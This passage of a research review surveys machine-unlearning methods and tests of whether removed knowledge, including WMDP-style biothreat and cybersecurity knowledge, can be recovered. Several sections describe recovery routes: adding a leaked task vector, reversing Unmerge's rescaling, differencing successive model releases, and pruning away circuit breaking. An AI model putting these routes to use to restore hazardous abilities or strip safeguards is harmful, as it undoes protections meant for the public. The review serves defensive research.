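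Such an estimate could be quite good. In the transformer layers of the smallest CLIP model, all 30 vectors for the car task agreed in sign on roughly 27% to 37% of the weights. If the signs were random, all 30 would almost never agree on a weight. Someone who repeats the fine-tuning with other settings would probably get many of the same signs. But these runs all started from the original model, whereas the holder would have to start from the unlearned one or a related public model.

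As with any fine-tuning on the forget set, a return of the knowledge would not prove that the weights had kept it.

The algebra suggests that negation mostly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, at least for knowledge from pre-training. The weights θ₀ that store this knowledge remain in the sum, and −λτ counteracts them. An operation that shrinks −λτ without damaging θ₀ could bring the knowledge back.

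A leak of τ itself would be worse than a leak of most other by-products of unlearning, because the vector a developer subtracts to remove an ability can also be added to strengthen it. When Kim and colleagues added their merged car vector to the original model, accuracy on cars rose from 59.6% to 87.1%.

### Unlearning without a separate forget model

*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) avoids fine-tuning on the forget set. It starts with a model trained on the forget and retain sets together, and treats the whole weight change from that training as if it were a merge of two task vectors, one for each set. It then estimates the forget vector and subtracts it.

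It first runs examples from both sets through the model, without training on them, to find the main directions of each layer's inputs. For each layer, it then calculates a low-rank change that matches the training change along the forget-set directions and avoids the retain-set ones. The exact solution keeps a fraction

$$g=\frac{1}{1+\gamma+\mu s^2}$$

of the training change along each forget-set direction. Here s measures how far the retain set shares that direction, from 0 to 1, and γ and μ are the penalties for a large change and for interference with the retain set. With γ = 0 and μ = 4, the method keeps all of a direction that only the forget set uses, half of one with s = 0.5, and a fifth of one that the two sets fully share. It multiplies the result by a strength α and subtracts it.

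Tang and colleagues tested this on a 100-class image classifier, removing five related classes at a time. When the starting model was pretrained, one version of Unmerge reduced accuracy on the forgotten classes to 0.1% and scored 79.3% on held-out images, close to the retrained reference's 80.5%. NegMerge left 3.4% on the forgotten classes and scored 73.5%. In a preliminary test on TOFU with a three-billion-weight Llama model, Unmerge reached a forget quality of 0.13 and RMU reached 0.09, and their utility was almost the same.

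The method needs a forget set whose members have something in common. It hardly changed the model when the forget set was randomly selected training images, because no direction was specific to them. It suits requests to remove a topic better than requests to delete one person's records.

Tang and colleagues also compared weights, using their measure of relative distance. Two independently retrained models differed from each other by 72% to 73%, and the model before unlearning differed from a retrained one by 75%. Unmerge moved the model's outputs on the forget set closer to those of a retrained model, but the difference in weights was still 75%.

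Reversing Unmerge may not require training. If the developer trained the model from scratch, the edit multiplies a layer's response along each forget-set direction by 1 − αg. This removes the response when αg is exactly 1 and only rescales it otherwise. For example, with g = 1 and α = 1.5, a response of 3.0 becomes −1.5, and multiplying by −2 restores it. Tang and colleagues usually chose an α above the value that would remove the response.

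Someone with the unlearned model and data similar to the forget and retain sets could try to estimate the directions and factors from the model's activations, then undo the rescaling. The paper's main experiments don't test this, and errors in the estimates would limit how well it worked. According to the paper, nobody should present an approximate method as a guarantee of deletion.

### When a later removal undoes an earlier one

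Removal requests usually arrive one at a time, and a developer who uses negation has to combine the task vectors. *CATA* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that combining them can bring forgotten material back without any attacker.

In one experiment, five ImageNet classes were removed from CLIP one after another. At each step, the vectors for the classes removed so far were averaged, and the average was applied to the original weights. Accuracy on the first class fell from 64% to 0% when it was removed. It was still 0% after the third removal, but rose to 4% after the fourth and 16% after the fifth.

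Lin and colleagues blame conflicting signs between the task vectors of different unlearning requests. Suppose the first request changes a weight by −6 and the second changes it by +2. The average is −2, so only a third of the first change remains. Their method, CATA, keeps the largest 30% of each vector's entries. For each weight, it then chooses the sign with the larger total, as TIES-Merging does, and averages only the entries with that sign. In this example, it would keep the full −6.

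With CATA, none of the five removed classes came back in the smaller CLIP model. In a larger one, accuracy on the fourth class rose from 0% to 8% after the fifth removal. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so 8% is four images and 16% is eight. With so few images, the direction of the effect is clear in the averaged model, but its exact size is uncertain.

Dilution may be a cause as well as conflict. A plain average of five vectors shrinks each one to a fifth of its size, even if they change entirely different weights. CATA divides by the number of vectors that agree on a weight, so a change found in only one vector keeps its full size. CATA therefore removes both conflict and dilution, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

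CATA also has the practical drawback that the developer must keep the original weights and the vector from every past request. Given what Kim and colleagues found when they added such a vector, this archive is a compact record of what people asked the developer to remove. Sparse vectors take little storage, as Lin and colleagues point out, so they would also be easy to copy.

### Merging a model that forgot too much with one that forgot too little

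Merging can also correct how strongly a model unlearns. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, an entry in a competition on removing sensitive content from language models, merges a model that forgets too much with one that forgets too little to get a better balance.

In the earlier toy model, Tarsk scored 3.0 and London 1.0 as Orla Venn's birthplace. If one unlearned model lowers the Tarsk score by 5.0 and the other by only 1.0, the second still answers Tarsk. An equal merge of the two lowers the score by 3.0, to zero, so the merged model answers London. It also does less damage elsewhere than the first model.

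The balance makes the unlearning easier to undo. If the score changes in proportion to the update, someone with the weights has to cancel more than 60% of the over-forgetting model's update before Tarsk wins again, but only a third of the merged model's. Like the two updates it came from, the merged update still counteracts knowledge in the original weights.

### Leaving a contribution out

Merging can give a real guarantee if the developer plans for it before training. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2026) develop this approach in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*. In its simplest form, each of n contributors' data trains a separate copy of a base model B, and the developer publishes the average:

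$$\theta_n=B+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i.$$

If contributor j asks for removal, the developer averages the other n − 1 vectors. Suppose three contributors change a weight by 2, 4 and 9. The published change is the average, 5. Without the third contributor it is 3, the same as if that person had never taken part. Negation would keep the third contribution in the sum and add an opposing term.

Someone who has only the new weights can't recover the removed data by pruning, rounding, merging or any other operation, because the data had no influence on those weights. Retraining gives the same guarantee but requires training the other copies again.

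The method can remove only fine-tuning data that the developer kept separate by contributor. Whatever the base model learned in pre-training stays in B, so the method can't remove the kind of knowledge that WMDP tests. If two contributors supply the same document, removing one contributor's data leaves the other's copy in place.

The remaining vectors must also be independent of the removed data. They are not independent if the developer used that data to choose the merging coefficients, or took a vote on signs, as in TIES-Merging, and did not repeat the vote without the removed vector. Kuo and colleagues avoid the sign problem by making every copy's changes follow one pattern of signs fixed in advance.

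Even an exact removal doesn't protect against someone who saved the earlier release. With plain averaging,

$$n\,\theta_n-(n-1)\,\theta_{n-1}=B+\tau_j,$$

which is the model trained on the removed contributor's data alone. In the example, 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9. The old release already contained that contribution, diluted among the others, and publishing the new one lets a holder of both isolate it exactly.

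## Tests of unlearning methods designed to resist recovery

Leaving a contributor's data out of a merge works only for developers who planned for it before training. For other developers, researchers have designed unlearning methods meant to survive later changes to the weights. They have tested most of these methods against fine-tuning, but rarely against pruning, rounding or merging.

Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to weight edits. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025; not the Lee and colleagues who studied image generators) tested RepNoise, a method that adds noise to the model's internal activations as it unlearns. RepNoise resisted other fine-tuning attacks better than one that slightly shrank all the weights before fine-tuning. The shrinking may not have restored anything by itself, but it did weaken the defence. Models can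 also resist a weight edit but not fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues used fine-tuning to restore many models that rounding the weights could not.

### Moving the model far from its original

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied small image classifiers, for which retraining a reference model takes little compute. They trained a ResNet-18 network on the CIFAR-10 photos and then made it unlearn 500 photos of airplanes. They chose atypical photos because a model can usually recognise a typical airplane without having been trained on that photo. The reference model classified just under half of the atypical photos correctly.

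Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the unlearned photos to about 50% and so seemed to have worked, but fine-tuning the models on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100%. The same fine-tuning left the reference model at about 50%, so the retained photos could not have taught the models the answers, and the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on photos the models had never seen had a somewhat weaker effect.

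The methods that failed include random relabelling, which trains on wrong labels, and circuit breaking, which turns activations on forget-set inputs away from their original direction. Methods that fine-tune on the retain set while shrinking the weights held up better. Two measurements helped to predict which methods would resist. One is the L2 distance between the original and unlearned weights, which is the length of δ:

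$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

The other is linear mode connectivity, which concerns models on the straight line θ₀ + tδ, where t runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the unlearned model). The two models are linearly connected if performance stays about as good all along the line, and separated by a barrier if it drops somewhere in between.

A toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another shows how a barrier can arise. The network returns its input unchanged with weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Halfway between these settings, the weights are (0, 0) and the output is always zero.

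The most vulnerable methods left the model close to the original, and one of them, SCRUB, produced no barrier between the two. The more resistant methods moved the model further and did produce a barrier. A barrier also separated the reference model from the original, even though both had started from the same random weights.

Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods to increase the separation. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the model by fine-tuning it on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg fine-tunes on the retain set with a loss term that rewards distance from the original. Both were much more resistant than earlier methods. A third method trains the model to perform badly at the midpoint of the line. It created a larger barrier than the other two but less distance, and it was less resistant, so distance predicted resistance better than barrier size did.

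The methods that best withstood fine-tuning also had the lowest accuracy on test photos, which Siddiqui and colleagues call a fundamental tension. Their unlearning runs made 100 passes through the data, a third as many as the original training, which is practical for a small classifier but not for most language models.

### Would distance protect against other edits?

Siddiqui and colleagues attacked the models only by fine-tuning. They zeroed 20% of the weights in one experiment and halved all of them in another, but they used these as unlearning methods, each followed by fine-tuning on the retain set. Any claim that distance also helps against rounding or interpolation is therefore an inference.

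Larger weight changes should survive rounding better, which is why Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to protect unlearning from quantization. The total distance the weights move can be a misleading measure of this, because it also depends on how many weights changed. In this example, the rounding step is 0.1 and both updates have length 10.

| Weights changed | Change to each | Share that round to a new value |
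|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | about 10% |

The second update is just as long, but rounding would erase most of its changes. A large model can therefore be far from its original and still be vulnerable to rounding.

The barrier probably matters more for interpolation. Averaging an unlearned model with a close sibling of the original gives a point near the middle of the line. If the models are linearly connected, that point still works and may have regained the knowledge. If there is a barrier, the average may be bad at everything, and the holder would have to move most of the way to the sibling to get a usable model, leaving little of the unlearned one. Siddiqui and colleagues measured accuracy along the line as a diagnostic but did not use interpolation as an attack.

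Neither distance nor a barrier proves that the knowledge has gone. In the toy network, changing the weights from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) moves the model a long way and creates a barrier, but the network does exactly what it did before. Distance predicted resistance among the methods in these experiments, but a developer who maximised distance could still produce a model that retains all the knowledge.

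### Penalising weights that hide an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, look at what the changed weights do by estimating a neuron's influence on an answer. They multiply the neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. The neuron makes the answer more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose several neurons together add 3.0 to the score for Tarsk as Orla Venn's birthplace. Unlearning can reduce their contribution to zero, or leave it unchanged and train other neurons to subtract 3.0. Yang and colleagues call the neurons that subtract "spurious unlearning neurons".

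One study compared a three-billion-parameter Llama model before and after several unlearning methods, including gradient difference, NPO and RMU. In most cases, negative influences grew much more than positive ones shrank. After gradient difference, the new negative influences appeared mainly in the parts of the attention blocks that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on.

Their method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference:

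$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}+\lambda\sum_{i\in N}\sum_{(x,y)}\left(A_i^{(s)}-A_i^{(s-1)}\right)^2.$$

Here A is the weight multiplied by the gradient of the answer's probability, s counts the training steps, and N is the set of weights whose influence is currently negative. Because increasing a negative influence is penalized, the training has to weaken positive ones instead.

The penalty has a possible loophole because it compares each step with the previous one instead of with the original model. A negative influence that grows by 1.0 in one step adds 1.0 to the sum, but the same growth spread over ten steps of 0.1 adds only 0.1 in total.

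Yang and colleagues tested SSIUU on FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about celebrities, using 5% of the questions as the forget set. They attacked the unlearned models by retraining them on 10% or 30% of the forget set, then tested them on the rest. They also tried retraining the models on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the celebrities. The table gives accuracy on forgotten questions after each attack. Accuracy was 0% before the attacks because they excluded questions that a model still answered correctly by luck. The last column gives each unlearned model's score on other FaithUn questions before any attack. The original model scored 89.2% on these.

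| Method | After 10% of forget set | After 30% of forget set | After ordinary instructions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% | 81.0% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 77.6% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% | 77.8% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 84.7% |

SSIUU clearly improves on gradient difference, the method it builds on. Its lead over NPO is too small to mean much, because the forget set has only about 33 questions and a single answer changes the score by at least three points. The questions also have three options, so the lowest scores could come from a few changed guesses. With a Qwen model of the same size, the lead over NPO was larger after training on 10% of the forget set (4.8% against 23.3%).

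On TOFU, retraining on 10% of the forget set raised overlap with the correct answers from below 20, on a scale of 0 to 100, to 31.8 for SSIUU, 45.4 for gradient difference and 88.0 for RMU. After training on ordinary instructions, RMU and gradient difference scored slightly lower than SSIUU, so SSIUU isn't the most resistant in every test.

The trade-off depends on λ. With the smallest value Yang and colleagues tried on FaithUn, the model was highly vulnerable to retraining. At ten times the value they chose, accuracy on questions outside the training data began to fall, and at an even higher value the model also did worse on the retain set.

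The SSIUU experiments did not include pruning, but there is good reason to expect some resistance to it. SSIUU's A is similar to the SNIP score used in set-difference pruning, but keeps the sign. The penalty therefore discourages the kind of weight that such pruning removes from an unlearned model, like B and C in the earlier toy network. If training instead weakens the weights that store the answer, pruning would have much less to undo. Running set-difference pruning on an SSIUU model would test this directly.

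### Moving the change to minor directions

Xiao and colleagues based a different remedy on their finding that further training easily reverses changes along the leading principal components but not along minor ones. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the average activation and the K leading components before calculating the unlearning loss. The second part of this is

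$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle h,v_k\rangle v_k,$$

where v₁ to v_K are the leading components. If h = (5, 1, 2) and the first axis is the only leading component, then P(h) = (0, 1, 2). The loss no longer depends on the 5, so training has to change the 1 or the 2.

Xiao and colleagues applied this to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which tries to make the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks perpendicular to the original outputs. The strongest versions also used CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an existing technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients.

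Each Llama-3.1-8B model was trained to unlearn the whole forget set. The attacker then fine-tuned it on 80% of that material and tested it on the other 20%, which shared little information with the fine-tuning portion. The table shows the results for MLP Breaking, with recovered shares calculated from the reported accuracies. The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 65.1% on MMLU.

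| Questions | Addition to MLP Breaking | Before and after fine-tuning | Recovered share | MMLU before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | None | 27.3%, 55.8% | 94% | 61.8% |
| Cybersecurity | CIR | 20.2%, 37.2% | 45% | 65.0% |
| Cybersecurity | CIR and MCU | 25.9%, 31.6% | 18% | 64.7% |
| Biology | None | 29.9%, 58.8% | 85% | 58.7% |
| Biology | CIR | 22.1%, 29.7% | 18% | 64.8% |
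| Biology | CIR and MCU | 22.8%, 26.4% | 9% | 64.5% |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU adds to it. The recovered shares exaggerate MCU's contribution on cybersecurity, because the model with CIR alone started below the 25% expected from guessing, and rising to 25% requires no knowledge. The final accuracies of 37.2% and 31.6% are a fairer comparison.

MCU reduces general ability only slightly, but it can weaken the initial unlearning. Adding it to RMU with CIR raised cybersecurity accuracy before the attack from 28.0% to 31.7%, but lowered accuracy after the attack from 50.5% to 43.3%. MCU is also sensitive to how it handles the average activation. Without that step, biology accuracy after fine-tuning was 35.4%, worse than with CIR alone.

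In a second attack, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models to reproduce the original model's activations on forget-set text. Cybersecurity accuracy rose to 58.6% for gradient ascent, which was full recovery, but only from 25.8% to 28.7% for MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU. This attack still relies on training. They did not try pruning or merging, and they left quantization to future work.

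MCU's theory of why minor directions are safe concerns how many training steps it takes to reverse a change, so it doesn't apply to weight edits such as directional ablation, which need no training. Ablation might do less harm along these directions than along the leading ones, because most text hardly uses them. But a change spread over hundreds of minor directions would be hard to find and remove. Either effect could be larger, so an MCU model's resistance to ablation has to be measured.

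### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

All of these methods adjust the original weights. Lee and colleagues instead tried to discard those weights through distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's predictions.

First, they showed that making a model behave as if it had never learned something doesn't stop it from relearning it quickly. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model only on the English. Then they fine-tuned the first model until its predictions almost exactly matched the reference model's in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster than the reference model. A student that started from random weights and learned to copy the same predictions then learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model did. They found the same pattern in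 models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

A reference model is not normally available to copy, so the next experiment used unlearned models as teachers. The students started from random weights and learned to match the teachers' predictions on the original pre-training text. The teachers had been unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes predictions on forget-set text as uncertain as possible. With all three methods, the students relearned the forgotten skill much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as the reference model. The results also depended on the quality of the teacher. RMU did worst on arithmetic, where its teacher was only 62% accurate on addition and subtraction after unlearning, compared with 80% for the best teacher.

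Such a student is trained from random weights, not by a small update to the original model θ₀, so pruning or ablation cannot uncover knowledge left over from θ₀. The student can learn only from the teacher's predictions, but if the teacher still gives the right answer a slightly higher probability than the wrong ones, the student may learn that too. Merging the student with fine-tuned versions of the original would probably fail as well, since a loss barrier usually separates networks trained from different random weights. Lee and colleagues did not test any of these edits on its own.

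Full distillation took as many training steps as the original pre-training. To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model instead of starting again:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)(\theta_0+\delta)+\alpha\beta N.$$

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the unlearned model to discard. Distillation then repairs the damage. In the small language and arithmetic models, a larger α made the model more resistant to recovery, but the repair took longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of retraining with 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining used, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

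Repair was much harder in Gemma-2-2B, a real language model. The table shows its MMLU accuracy after distillation.

| α | MMLU |
|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% (guessing) |

Lee and colleagues chose 0.25 for their WMDP experiments. UNDO made the models slower to relearn hazardous knowledge, even when attackers shrank the weights first. But its trade-off between resistance to relearning and loss of general ability was about the same as that of other methods.

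Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They repaired Gemma with 300 million tokens, 0.015% of its original training data. With α = 0.6, the small models needed 20% to 35% of theirs, which for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. They expect large developers to have the compute and data for training on that scale. Many already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning before distilling would add little to the cost.

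The lower-compute setting also lacks UNDO's main advantage against weight edits. With α = 0.25 and no noise, distillation starts from 0.75(θ₀ + δ), the unlearned model scaled down. Brief distillation changes those weights but may leave much of their original structure in place. UNDO's resistance to fine-tuning on WMDP therefore doesn't imply that pruning or ablation would fail there.

### Filtering the pre-training data

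A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn can leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They first flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, 8.4% of those in the main training stage. In another version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final training stage and kept the harmless ones.

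Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks. The larger drawback is that developers must decide what to filter out before pre-training starts, so filtering can't help with a model that already exists or a removal request that arrives later.

The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with the best protection added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't increase their hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking in unfiltered models. The models were fairly weak, since the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions.

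Multiple-choice scores also make it hard to tell how much the filtered models know. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and used a second test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on that test. An attack that adds optimized changes to the activations raised their scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the second test, so it probably improved their guessing.

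The tampering tests included only this attack and the two kinds of fine-tuning, not pruning, rounding or merging. But a filtered model has no unlearning update to undo, and these edits can't recover text the model was never trained on. They might recover information from documents that the filter missed.

Filtered models can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They answered questions about a biology paper well when given its abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but fine-tuning combined with the abstracts defeated every defence. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find such documents could also read them without the model, so the model may add little. They see the ability as useful for a company that keeps its weights private, because it could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

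If a model was trained on filtered data and then circuit-broken, someone with its weights may be able to prune away the circuit breaking. This should restore the model's ability to read about the filtered subject, but not give it knowledge it never had.

O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, so a filtered one could serve as the retrained reference model that WMDP lacks. A researcher could unlearn the biology material in the unfiltered model, prune the result or round its weights, and compare its accuracy with the filtered model's. The comparison would be approximate because the filter removed some harmless text too, but accuracy well above the filtered model's would be strong evidence that hazardous knowledge had returned.
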